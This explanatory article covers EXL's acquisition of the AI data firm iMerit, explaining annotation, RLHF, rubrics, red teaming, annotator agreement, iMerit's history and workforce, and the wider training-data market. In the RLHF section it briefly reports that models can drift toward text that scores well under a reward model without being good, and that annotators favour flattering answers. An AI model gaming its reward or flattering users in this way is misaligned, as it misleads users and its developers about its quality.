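# EXL's acquisition of the AI data company iMerit for up to $310 million

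## What EXL bought: the human work behind training and testing AI models

ExlService Holdings (EXL), a Nasdaq-listed outsourcing, data and AI services company, signed an agreement on 22 June 2026 to buy the AI data company iMerit for up to $310 million. EXL (2026) announced the deal on 24 June, with $170 million to be paid upfront and up to $140 million more over two years if iMerit meets agreed milestones. The sale closed on 31 July, according to Kelley Drye, the law firm that represented iMerit.

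EXL runs business processes for insurers, banks, healthcare companies and other large firms, and sells them data and AI services. In its statement of 3 August on the closing, EXL (2026) put its workforce at about 68,000. iMerit employs annotators and recruits outside experts, whom it calls Scholars. These people produce the data that AI labs and other firms use to train and test models, and they do it in Ango Hub, iMerit's own software. (An AI lab, here, is a company that builds foundation models: large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.)

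EXL's announcement calls iMerit a leader in "AI model training, evaluation and reinforcement learning". iMerit mostly supplies the labels, written answers, rankings, scores and corrections that other companies need to train their models, rather than building models itself. People make or check all of this material.

### Labels for images, video and lidar

Annotation means adding labels or notes to data so that a model can learn from it. To build a system that finds pedestrians in photographs, engineers need photographs in which people have already marked the pedestrians. During training, the model predicts where the pedestrians are in each image, and software measures how far the prediction is from the human label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The predictions improve over many thousands of images. Because the model learns to match the labels, it tends to learn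 any mistake that recurs in them.

The marks depend on the purpose. An annotator may draw a box around a car, trace the outline of a tumour, put points on the joints of a body, run a line along a lane marking, or assign every pixel to a class such as road or sky (semantic segmentation). iMerit offers all of these. In video, an object such as a cyclist must also keep the same identity number from one frame to the next.

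Lidar data is harder still to annotate. A lidar sensor fires laser pulses and times their return, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points instead of a picture. The annotator fits a box, or cuboid, around the points that belong to a vehicle and sets the box's position and rotation. iMerit's *3D Point Cloud & LiDAR Annotation* also describes assigning a class to every point and giving each object matching labels in the lidar cloud and the camera image. A single frame of a busy city junction can contain more than 100 objects. At 150 metres and beyond, the points on a truck become sparse and annotators are least certain. Rain, fog and snow degrade the signal further.

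Software now does much of this work. It places an initial cuboid, carries it through a sequence of frames, and copies labels such as "parked" until the scene changes. An annotator then corrects the errors. iMerit says that more than 6,000 full-time annotators do such work, that each must score at least 80% on an assessment before joining a project, and that every job is checked in two stages.

### Written answers for fine-tuning

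Text models require a different kind of human work. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer a question. To make it do so, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples that each pair a prompt with a good answer.

In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert explains that training continues with the same next-token objective, but the program usually counts errors only on the answer, not the prompt. The model therefore learns to answer prompts rather than write them. The quality of the written answers matters more than their number. As few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough to specialise a model in one field, while a general-purpose assistant takes roughly a million prompts.

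iMerit's *Expert Chain of Thought Reasoning for AI Performance Evaluation* describes one such job. A consumer technology company wanted prompts and answers with the reasoning written out step by step. iMerit supplied 80 experts in applied mathematics, law, biology, linguistics, philosophy, journalism, world affairs and economics, matched tasks to their fields, and built the client's review into the process. iMerit reports very high accuracy but gives no figure.

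### Ranked answers and the reward model

Writing a good answer is slow, and many questions have no single right answer. People can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this by training a model to produce answers that score well under a reward learned from people's judgments.

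Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks an AI model whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the model produces two answers. The first warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking the doctor about an alternative. The second says that a low dose is fine. A physician reads both and prefers the first. The physician's choice, stored with the prompt and both answers, is a unit of preference data.

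Engineers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Call the two numbers rA and rB. The standard assumption, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, is that

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because only the difference counts, and equal scores give 0.5. To fit the model, engineers minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the expert's choice. If the expert chose A, the loss here is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the training program would push rA up and rB down. After many such comparisons, the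 reward model can score answers that no expert has read.

The language model then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model only approximates the physician's judgment, and its scores are least reliable on text unlike anything the experts ranked. Without the penalty, training would tend to produce badly written text that scores well.

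So a limited number of human judgments can steer a very large number of machine answers, and any flaw in those judgments spreads just as widely. Lambert notes that annotators tend to favour longer answers, answers that flatter the user, and answers with a good opening. The preferred answer may also be wrong, because annotators only have to judge it better than the other one on the screen.

The comparisons also lose value as models change, because they work best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one. Labs therefore buy them in rounds. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the lab can expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones while both sides settle what they want.

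According to iMerit's *RLHF Services*, an expert ranks the model's outputs against criteria agreed for the project, and a second expert with the relevant skills reviews the ranking. The software then sends a sample to the client, and anything the client rejects goes back for another review. For a professional social network building an assistant for job seekers, iMerit's experts rated whole conversations on responsibility, accuracy, coherence, value and style.

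### Scoring guides and reasoning steps

A preference records which answer won but not why. To record the reasons, experts write scoring guides called rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs, each of which a grader can check separately. For the ibuprofen question, a physician might award five points for the warning about bleeding and three for the advice to ask a doctor, and subtract four for an invented dosage. An answer that gave the warning but invented a dosage and left out the advice would score one point out of eight, and anyone reading the score sheet could see where it went wrong.

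Rubrics were first used to test models and are now used to train them. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so a correct one can earn a reward without human judgment. No program can do the same for a treatment plan or a legal brief, but a rubric can partly make up for this. The expert writes the criteria once, a second model scores each new answer against them, and the total score serves as the reward.

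Even when a model's final answer can be checked, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models often reach the correct one through unsound reasoning. One pattern, which they call "Miracle Steps", is an abrupt jump to the correct result without a valid derivation, and their experiments link it to recall of memorised answers. Training that rewards only the final answer also rewards these jumps, which creates demand for people who can follow a derivation and identify the step that fails. In *Deep Reasoning Lab*, the part of iMerit's software built for this work, experts set multi-step problems, classify the errors in the model's output, and write corrections with explanations, which become training data.

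An unnamed AI lab asked iMerit for 600 original mathematics problems that the lab's development model could not solve, with each faulty step corrected, in two weeks. According to iMerit's *Tormenting a frontier model to fail 100% time*, the company recruited more than 60 people with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics, then rejected 66% of them, some because they could not write good problems and others because they lacked the temperament to teach a model. That left about twenty people, or some thirty problems each. iMerit advertises a 100% failure rate for the model on the finished set. Because the experts chose problems the model would fail, this figure doesn't measure its general ability, but the lab can use the failures to decide where to train it next.

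### Red teaming and evaluation

Red teaming means trying to provoke a model into bad answers before someone else does. Software can try known attacks in bulk. NVIDIA, for example, publishes a free toolkit that covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability. People look for attacks that are not yet known, and NVIDIA treats its human red teams' findings as critical when deciding whether to release a model.

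iMerit sells tests with contradictory or incomplete inputs, probes for bias across cultures, and audits for unsafe answers. In the main example in iMerit's *Red Teaming*, a conversational AI company wanted a chatbot that would be safe in ten languages, among them Hindi and Bengali. Subject experts generated and reviewed 60,000 prompts, some of which mixed Hindi and English in one sentence as speakers in India commonly do. The client used the material to train the model, so the job was as much fine-tuning as attack. The two often run together, since a prompt that breaks a model, paired with a better answer, makes a useful training example.

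Evaluation is the broader work of testing a model's answers against a standard, whether people, programs or other models do the grading. It uses much of the same raw material. iMerit says clients can use Ango Hub to turn labelled conversations into tests, scored turn by turn or graded against a rubric, and rerun them automatically whenever their engineers change the model. Clients have to keep these tests out of their training data, because a model trained on the answers will pass without having learned much.

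### Checking the people who check the models

All of this depends on good human judgments. The usual safeguard is to have several people do the same task. iMerit's *Human vs. Model Agreement* recommends three to five annotators, with a senior annotator or a panel of experts to settle disagreements. Clients can also mix in tasks with known answers. iMerit lets them mark these as benchmarks and score each annotator's attempt against the reference answer.

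Raw agreement between annotators flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as one of the earliest and most widely used corrections, removes that share:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two physicians might sort 200 model answers into "safe" and "unsafe" and agree on 170 of them, a rate of 0.85. If each calls half the answers safe, their expected rate of agreement by chance is 0.50. Kappa is their agreement above chance (0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − 0.50 = 0.50), which gives 0.70.

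The correction for chance lowers the score most when one label dominates, as it does in a search for rare dangerous answers. If both physicians call 95% of the answers safe, chance agreement rises to 90.5%, and an observed agreement of 92% yields a kappa of only about 0.16. Researchers disagree over whether such a low score is fair in these cases, and some report an alternative coefficient next to it. Cohen's kappa also handles only two annotators, so a project with the three to five that iMerit recommends needs a related measure such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. James warns against fixed pass marks for any of these measures, since the score depends on the task as well as on the annotators' care. iMerit gives the example of sarcasm in tweets, where alpha often fell below 0.35.

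High agreement does not prove that the annotators are right. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that graders may converge on surface features only loosely related to quality. Five people without medical training might all prefer a confident, well-formatted answer about ibuprofen that is wrong, and their kappa, a measure of agreement, would still be perfect. Fixing that requires someone who knows the pharmacology rather than more annotators, and five physicians' opinions cost much more than five opinions on where a car's edges are in an image.

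### From simple labels to specialists

People can improve a model only at tasks they know how to do and it does not yet do well. When models struggled to tell a bicycle from a motorcycle or follow a plain instruction, almost any careful adult could help. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, about 10,000 good human-written examples were enough to produce a leading fine-tuned model. Developers now mostly start with good prompts, often written by people, then have a strong model produce variations and a model write the answers. He finds that new or unfamiliar tasks still require human data, and gives professional work in healthcare and law as the current example. In his book he adds that, apart from providing preferences, people now work mainly on prompts and on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

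HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, illustrates this division of labour. A language model generated most of the conversations, and 262 physicians in 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics that define a good answer. *Medmarks* (2026) counts 48,562 distinct criteria in these rubrics. A model then grades answers against the criteria. Researchers have since used HealthBench for training as well as testing.

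There is still no settled view on what to ask expensive experts to do. Yang and colleagues had practicing lawyers judge machine-written work on 30 realistic legal tasks, both by scoring it against a rubric and by choosing the better of two documents. The researchers had used a single model with varied instructions to produce documents at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order much more closely than their rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Choosing also took less than half the time. The researchers valued the lawyers' hours at about $48,500, or roughly $16 for each of some 3,000 judgments.

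The gap is wide enough to suggest that experienced lawyers recognise quality that their colleagues' checklists miss. But the study covered only thirty tasks in one profession, using rubrics from an existing test, so it can't show whether the same is true in medicine or engineering. A ranking also gives a developer less to act on than an itemised score. A training-data company like iMerit can sell either format, since both require lawyers' work.

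Both formats are open to automation, and how far models can replace the experts is a question for the whole market in such data. For now, attempts at automation still rely on expert work. For example, *Rubricon* (October 2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics by machine, evaluated the generated rubrics by comparing their scores with those from rubrics written by physicians, lawyers, finance specialists and other experts.

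## How iMerit grew from image labelling to expert feedback, 2012 to early 2026

iMerit's first workers were not physicians or mathematicians. In 2012 the company began operations in Metiabruz, a conservative Muslim neighbourhood of Kolkata, with a centre that employed only women. MIT Solve's *iMerit Technology Services* (2018), the company's application to a programme that supports social ventures, sets out the business model: find educated people from poor families, train them, and sell their work to companies that need large amounts of labelled data.

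iMerit's founder, Radha Ramaswami Basu, had spent 20 years at HP and then taken the software company Support.com public as its chief executive. In 2007 she and her husband, Dipak Basu, started the Anudip Foundation, which teaches digital skills to poor women and young people in India. IFC, the World Bank Group's private investment arm, says Anudip has taught more than 85,000 learners and helped 60,000 people find jobs. According to *No Ceiling Stories*, a profile by the Indian venture capital firm Kalaari, the idea for iMerit came from Metiabruz, where women trained in fine embroidery proved very precise at data tasks.

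Anudip also supplied recruits. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes one of them, Zartaj, who left an Urdu-language girls' school in Metiabruz, married early and taught at a nearby school. She saw no future in a teacher's income, so she took an Anudip course. She then joined iMerit as a trainee and was still there more than seven years later.

iMerit wrote both social and business objectives into its articles of association. It called recruits from poor households "impact employees", and in 2018 it reported that they made up 80% of its staff, against a target of at least 60%. About half the staff were women. The application is loose about what counts as poor: it sets the limit at a family income of $200 a month in one place and says in another that the 80% came from families on less than $100. Both figures are the company's own.

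### From product listings to street scenes and scans

iMerit's early work had little to do with AI. Its staff sorted product listings for online shops and vetted social media posts, according to *Coughing, colonoscopies and porn*, a 2019 New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Its clients in 2016 included eBay and Microsoft, according to the GES 2016 speaker profile *Basu, Radha Ramaswami*. By March 2018 iMerit had more than 1,300 employees at six centres, three in Kolkata and one each in Ranchi, Bhubaneswar and New Orleans. More than 90% of its customers were in the United States.

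By then developers of image-recognition systems needed far more labelled pictures than their own engineers could produce. Many bought labels from crowdsourcing services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anonymous people at home earn a few cents per task. iMerit offered full-time staff in offices, which gave clients more control over the workers' training and methods. An office team cost more to run than a crowd, but a carmaker could teach its rules to one team that would keep applying them. In 2019 iMerit disclosed that its workers were also contributing to SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's data-labelling service for businesses.

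The reporter visited five iMerit offices that year and saw workers labelling stop signs and pedestrians for self-driving cars, and factories and oil tankers in satellite photographs. In New Orleans, where iMerit served clients who wanted their data to stay in the United States, staff listened to recordings of coughs for a system meant to detect illness by phone. In Bhubaneswar, Namita Pradhan, aged 24, watched about a dozen colonoscopy videos a day and drew boxes around polyps, small growths that can lead to cancer.

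Pradhan had no medical training and had learned the task in seven days of video calls with a non-practising doctor in California. George Shih, a radiologist and co-founder of a medical AI company, told the reporter that such work needs people with a background in anatomy and pathology. Shih had a commercial interest in the question, but iMerit later moved toward the kind of hiring he recommended.

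### Four investors, and what they made

iMerit grew on little outside money. Its backers were Omidyar Network, Khosla Impact, the Michael and Susan Dell Foundation and the British government's development finance institution, CDC Group, which later took the name British International Investment (BII). All four look for social benefit as well as profit. Venture Intelligence's *AI-model training firm iMerit acquired by Exl Service for $310-M* puts the total they invested between July 2012 and February 2020 at about $24 million.

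iMerit's largest and best-documented funding round was a $20 million investment led by CDC, announced on 18 February 2020 (iMerit, 2020). HRNxt (2020) reported that iMerit's three earlier backers also took part. For earlier rounds, CB Insights gives dates, and Wellfound's *iMerit Technology Funding* and ZoomInfo's *How Much Did iMerit Raise?* give amounts.

| Date | Round | Amount | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
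| July 2012 and 2013 | Series A, first two parts | $1 million on record, not clearly tied to either date | Omidyar Network; possibly others |
| 2015 | Series A, third part | $3.5 million | Khosla Impact, Omidyar Network, Michael and Susan Dell Foundation |
| February 2020 | Series B | $20 million | CDC Group (lead), with the three earlier investors |
| November 2021 | Unnamed venture round | $12.8 million, unconfirmed | CDC Group |

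The last row comes from one database, Startup Intros. CB Insights and Inc42, an Indian business site, both date iMerit's most recent funding to February 2020. If the 2021 round took place, iMerit's total funding is roughly $37 million.

Two days after EXL announced the purchase, VCCircle's *MSDF, Omidyar, Khosla Impact, BII strike multibaggers with iMerit exit* (2026) reported that all four investors had made "multibaggers", holdings that return several times their cost. A rough calculation supports this for the group as a whole. The upfront payment of $170 million is about seven times the $24 million iMerit had raised by 2020, or between four and five times the total if the disputed round is included.

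The investors' returns differ from those ratios because founders and staff usually own part of a company like this, and each investor's gain depends on the valuation at which it bought. Suppose the $20 million invested in 2020 bought a quarter of iMerit, valuing it at $80 million. A quarter of the upfront payment would be $42.5 million, a little over twice the investment. If the same money had bought only an eighth, the upfront payment would barely have covered it, and any significant profit would depend on the later payments. The early investors, who put in far less when iMerit occupied a few rooms in Kolkata, could earn a large multiple much more easily than CDC could.

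In February 2020 iMerit had about 3,000 employees and told investors it would have 10,000 by 2023. In 2018 it had aimed to reach 10,000 employees and $50 million in revenue within twelve months. It never reached 10,000 employees. Its Indian unit had revenue of about 246 crore rupees in the 2024 financial year, according to Inc42. In 2025 the unit's revenue grew about 8% to 267 crore (roughly $32 million), with a profit after tax of 22 crore, a margin of about 8%, according to Venture Intelligence. The unit's accounts cover only part of the business, and the whole group had revenue of about $59 million by the time of the sale.

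### Ango Hub

EXL named two assets when it explained the purchase: the Ango software and the Scholars network. iMerit bought the first and built the second.

iMerit had written some software before. In 2018 it ran its projects through a cloud platform with dashboards that tracked output and quality at every centre, and new staff practised on simulated versions of the labelling tools. It also wanted machine-learning "helpers" to speed up the labelling, and applied to MIT Solve partly to fund a small team of engineers to build them.

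In the end iMerit bought Ango.ai, which already had such tools. Gökalp and Gökhan Urul had founded the company in Ankara in 2020, and it raised $720,000 from two funds the next year, according to Startup Teknoloji's *Turkish startup Ango.ai acquired by iMerit*. Neither side disclosed the price of the acquisition. iMerit launched the combined product, Ango Hub, on 3 August 2023, and planned versions for medical AI, self-driving vehicles and precision farming (iMerit, 2023).

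At that point the product was mainly a labelling tool with automation added. iMerit's *Ango Hub* describes a feature that uses a trained model to label the objects in a frame before a person looks at it. Another feature finds an object's outline once the annotator has roughly enclosed it, and a third reads text in images. Deep Reasoning Lab, the part of the product for correcting language models, was in place by July 2025. The analyst firm Verdantix's entry on the product, also titled *Ango Hub*, lists managing experts among the product's functions, so a client can manage people and data in the same system.

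iMerit (2025) reports that its physicians helped improve an ambient scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The program turns speech into text and then summarises the text, and it can make mistakes at either stage. The company's descriptions of the job and of the software suggest that the work would run roughly as follows.

A project manager loads the recordings and sets the order of tasks and checks. The model transcribes a consultation and drafts a note, and a physician compares the draft with what was said. Suppose the patient says she has stopped taking her tablets, but the draft lists them as current medication. If the transcript is right, the model made the error when it drafted the note. The physician corrects the note and marks the error. Under iMerit's usual procedure, a second expert then reviews the correction, and the client checks a sample.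 The developers train the next version of the model on the corrected notes, and the process repeats.

iMerit gives no error rates for the scribe from before or after this work, so the improvement rests on the company's word. The same goes for its other case studies. For the consumer technology company whose 80 experts wrote out step-by-step answers, iMerit counts 2,000 tasks covering more than 30 types of reasoning. That comes to 25 tasks per expert. Pradhan drew hundreds of boxes on colonoscopy videos, and a business that lives on 25 careful answers per person needs different workers and can charge them out at different rates.

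### Scholars

By 2025, software had taken over much of what iMerit's annotators used to do. "The era of easy AI tasks is mostly over," Basu told The Straits Times that year. Until recently the work had required a high-school education, some English and basic computer skills, according to Mohan in the newspaper's report, *AI data jobs attract highly skilled Indians*. By then most of iMerit's employees were graduates. One of them, Sushovan Das, was a 28-year-old dentist who had found clinic work repetitive. He led 35 annotators who were training an American client's model to read X-ray and ultrasound reports and tell whether a cancer had spread locally or to distant parts of the body.

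The graduates iMerit employed could not cover every field that AI labs asked about. On 9 July 2025 iMerit announced that its outside Scholars were widely available to clients. The company says it has thousands of them, with graduate degrees or higher in subjects including medicine, mathematics, computer science, law, finance and linguistics. They work from home through a web browser and, iMerit says, live in almost every country.

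iMerit describes Scholars as an invitation-only community, but anyone with a legal right to work can apply. iMerit's *Expert Workforce*, a page for applicants, puts the time needed at under half an hour. Staff then review the applicant's qualifications and set assessments, and the results decide which projects the person is invited to join. A degree isn't enough. Robert Laing, who runs the specialist workforce, says the company also looks for motivation, creativity and critical thinking, and for people who can observe their own reasoning. The mathematics project for which iMerit turned away 66% of its recruits suggests that, at least on some jobs, the tests are real.

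Pay depends on specialty, experience and location. iMerit says some of its most experienced Scholars earn up to $500 an hour, but it publishes no average or minimum. It pays every two weeks, asks Scholars to work no more than eight hours a day, and pays nothing extra for overtime or public holidays. Scholars are contractors who handle their own taxes. Because the amount of work varies with clients' needs, iMerit tells them not to rely on the work as their only income.

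Under these terms, Scholars are doing gig work in the ordinary sense, however good the hourly rate, because they have no guaranteed hours, paid holidays or promise of further work. iMerit says the programme "is not gig-style labeling", and one of its organisers writes that Scholars are "more than contractors or consultants". The work may well be more collaborative than the usual online piecework. iMerit quotes a language specialist in Turkey who praises the team and the support.

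High rates also limit how much clients can use such experts. Sani Bari, the surgeon who set up iMerit's medical division, told Mohan that it is "cost-prohibitive" to have senior surgeons teach a model to recognise organs. The surgeons instead teach iMerit's experienced annotators skills that Bari calls very narrow but deep, and the annotators do the labelling. This arrangement is much like Pradhan's seven days of video calls. The savings are large because an annotation specialist typically costs $25 to $35 an hour in the United States, while an equally skilled one in India costs $5 to $7.

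### Employees, sites and contractors

iMerit's workforce is therefore in two parts, and only the first has a reasonably firm count. iMerit gave its staff in mid-2025 as more than 100 people in the United States and more than 5,000 in India and Bhutan. Mohan also reported 5,000 employees that year, with 12 centres in India besides the sites in the other two countries.

Other counts of iMerit's workforce differ. FiftyTwo's *Human Touch*, a magazine feature from around the company's tenth anniversary, and BW Businessworld's *Creating a Positive Social Impact* both gave 5,500, and the latter added that more than half were women. Inc42 listed 6,636 employees in the spring of 2025, and iMerit has advertised more than 6,000 full-time annotators. SSF Global (2026) gave only "3,000+" in an article on the sale, probably an old number, since it matches iMerit's headcount in early 2020. These sources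 support no estimate more precise than 5,000 to 6,600. They agree more closely that the workforce roughly quadrupled between 2018 and about 2022, then grew slowly or not at all.

The second part, the Scholars, has no published total beyond "thousands". A headcount can also make a network like this look bigger than it is, because a specialist who answers a few technical queries a year counts the same as one who works every week.

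### Pay and conditions

Most independent reporting on jobs like these covers the industry as a whole. A 2019 New York Times report is the main exception, because the reporter sat with iMerit's staff, though in offices the company had agreed to open.

An iMerit executive told the reporter that Pradhan and her colleagues earned $150 to $200 a month and that each brought in $800 to $1,000 of revenue. Wages therefore took about a fifth of what clients paid, and the rest covered offices, managers, software, sales and any profit. iMerit's business depended on this gap between Indian pay and American prices. The pay came to roughly a dollar an hour for a full working week, which was about average for data entry in India, and the reporter described such work there as "a ticket to the middle class". In 2025, a Scholar on the top rate could earn more in one hour than Pradhan earned in two months of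 2019.

The report also covered disturbing material. Some of iMerit's clients were building systems to remove pornography and violence from social networks, which required labelled examples. Liz O'Sullivan, who had managed annotation at the AI company Clarifai and worked closely with iMerit, said iMerit mixed such images with harmless ones and put the people who handled them in separate rooms, while other vendors set no limit. She still thought the work could cause post-traumatic stress disorder. iMerit said it did not force anyone to look at offensive material and took the work only when it could improve monitoring systems. O'Sullivan compared iMerit favourably with its rivals, but she had worked on the client's side. The reporter did not quote any iMerit worker who labelled violent images.

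Low staff turnover is the best evidence in the company's favour. Mohan reported that only 5% to 10% of workers left iMerit and its competitor NextWealth each year, a rare rate in Indian information technology. This suggests that most found the work tolerable, although they may have had few other offers in small towns. Both founders told Mohan that small-town graduates were cheaper to employ and less likely to quit, so low turnover was part of the business case from the start.

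iMerit's social claim is harder to assess. In 2018 the company set its 80% of staff from poor families apart from the rest of the technology sector. Yet a survey by Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, which FiftyTwo cites, found that over 80% of all data annotation employees in India came from rural, semi-rural or underserved backgrounds. The two definitions differ, but on this measure iMerit may have been typical of its trade. Its investors might have tracked the benefits more closely. Bond (2025), a network of British development charities, found that BII had made limited progress in producing data on whom its investments reach and how much poor people and women gain. That criticism covers BII's whole portfolio and is no finding about iMerit.

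Research on the wider industry is bleaker. Aapti Institute and GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), based on meetings with researchers, campaigners and policymakers, lists low pay, unpaid work and mental trauma among the common problems. *Whose AI Dream?* (Sambasivan and Prabhat, 2022), based on interviews with 25 annotators in India and 22 industry experts and AI practitioners, concludes that people higher up dictate the annotators' work according to their own priorities. Urvashi Aneja, who directs an Indian research group, told Context that the workers "are at the bottom of the AI value chain". These findings are not specifically about iMerit, but its annotators also follow distant clients' rules, often without knowing who the clients are.

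Pay for specialists is just as hard to establish. Hardik Dave, who runs the Indian data company Indika AI, said in an article reposted as iMerit's *Secret to AI Profitability Is Hiring a Lot More Doctorates* that a radiologist in India might earn 100,000 rupees, or $1,200, for a few hours of training work. He told Mohan that his company paid a radiologist or lawyer a base rate of $3 to $6 an hour. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the first covers a few hours a day over a long period. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat any vendor's top rate as normal, including iMerit's $500.

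BehanBox, an Indian news site on women's lives, attributes the low pay to competition in *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026). It reports that clients push vendors to lower their prices, and the vendors compete by cutting labour costs. It also describes vendors that hire thousands of people to look large enough for a big contract, then leave them waiting for weeks or months without work or pay. iMerit's permanent jobs should protect its employees from that, if the company keeps them on between projects. Its Scholars have no such protection and lose their income when a lab stops ordering work.

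## The market for human-made training data in 2025 and 2026

An AI lab can stop ordering training data for reasons unrelated to the workers who produce it. In June 2025, Google, the largest customer of the training-data company Scale AI, planned to leave because its rival Meta was buying nearly half of Scale.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale started in 2016 with contractors who labelled text and images, and later added better-paid contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees. Its revenue reached $870 million in 2024, mostly from companies that build generative models. On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion for a 49% stake (Fortune, 2025). That price implied a valuation of just over $29 billion, about twice the previous one.

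Meta's stake in Scale AI carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale said it would remain independent. But Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" team. He took roughly ten colleagues with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Meta and Scale also agreed to do much more business with each other.

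Scale AI's customers reacted within days of the Meta deal. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report, put Google's spending with Scale at about $150 million in 2024 and its planned spending for 2025 at about $200 million. Google wanted to move all its key contracts and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. The following week, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its own work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

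Labs care who owns a supplier because they have to show it what they are building. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, and they feared that Meta would learn their research priorities. The 600 mathematics problems that iMerit wrote to defeat a lab's unreleased model would show a competitor where that model is weak. Non-voting shares only partly address this concern, because a chief executive who leaves to join the investor still knows a good deal about his former customers. Neither report alleges that Scale passed anything to Meta.

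Meta's investment probably hastened departures from Scale that had other causes as well. OpenAI's spokesperson told Metz that the company had begun winding down its work with Scale before the deal, because it needed more specialised data for models that reason and for agents that carry out tasks. Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Google had been trying for more than a year to spread its orders among more suppliers. It is therefore hard to say how much of the lost work Scale would have kept under a neutral owner.

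Scale also stayed in business after its deal with Meta. In November 2025 its finance chief said the company was "not captive to Meta" and still worked with all the major AI labs, though he declined to name any, according to Newsio (2025). Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue rose by less than 15%, to just under $1 billion. Scale AI (2026) reports that its data business did best in the second half of the year, after the deal, and became profitable. Some of that growth may have come from Meta's spending, since the two companies had agreed to expand their commercial relationship.

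Scale's new chief executive, Jason Droege, moved investment from labelling to AI applications for large companies and governments, a business that depends far less on the trust of Meta's competitors. Revenue from the applications more than doubled in the second half of 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale a $500 million contract, five times the size of one from September 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported.

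iMerit's sale to EXL raised no such conflict, since EXL does not compete with the labs to build foundation models.

### Scale's competitors

Scale's competitors saw a chance to win business. Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, called neutrality "no longer optional" for a supplier. Handshake, which was building a network of experts with doctorates, said demand had tripled overnight. Labelbox expected to gain hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by the end of 2025. All three were selling to the customers they were describing, so their remarks are better evidence of their sales pitches than of how much work moved from Scale.

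Surge AI was already bigger than Scale. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, built it without outside investors, and its revenue passed $1 billion in 2024. In July 2025, Vinn and Hu (2025) reported that Surge was looking to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation above $15 billion. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion and says the valuations discussed that year went as high as $30 billion. Surge is private, and both of Moreau's figures are uncertain.

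Mercor grew fastest. It started in 2023 as a recruiting business that used AI to screen job candidates, then turned to finding experts for AI labs. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That implies revenue of about $360 million for 2025.

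Some published figures for Mercor are much larger because they multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts this annualised figure at $760 million at the end of 2025, $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October. The first two fit the half-year total reasonably well, since growth at a steady rate from $63 million a month in December to $167 million in June would bring in about $640 million over the six months. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that Mercor calls the June figure "annual recurring revenue". That term usually describes subscriptions, which renew automatically, unlike orders for expert work.

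On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive lists NVIDIA and Salesforce among the investors and says that the total includes a purchase of employees' shares (Foody, 2026). Some of the money therefore did not go into the business.

Newer and smaller suppliers also raised money. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The same month, The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* described a Chinese company that had reached a $1 billion valuation on $30 million of orders.

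| Company | Value | Revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Over $29 billion (June 2025) | $870 million (2024) | About 33 |
| Surge AI | Over $15 billion, sought (July 2025) | Over $1 billion (2024) | About 15 |
| Surge AI | Up to $30 billion, discussed (2025) | $1.4 billion (2025) | About 21 |
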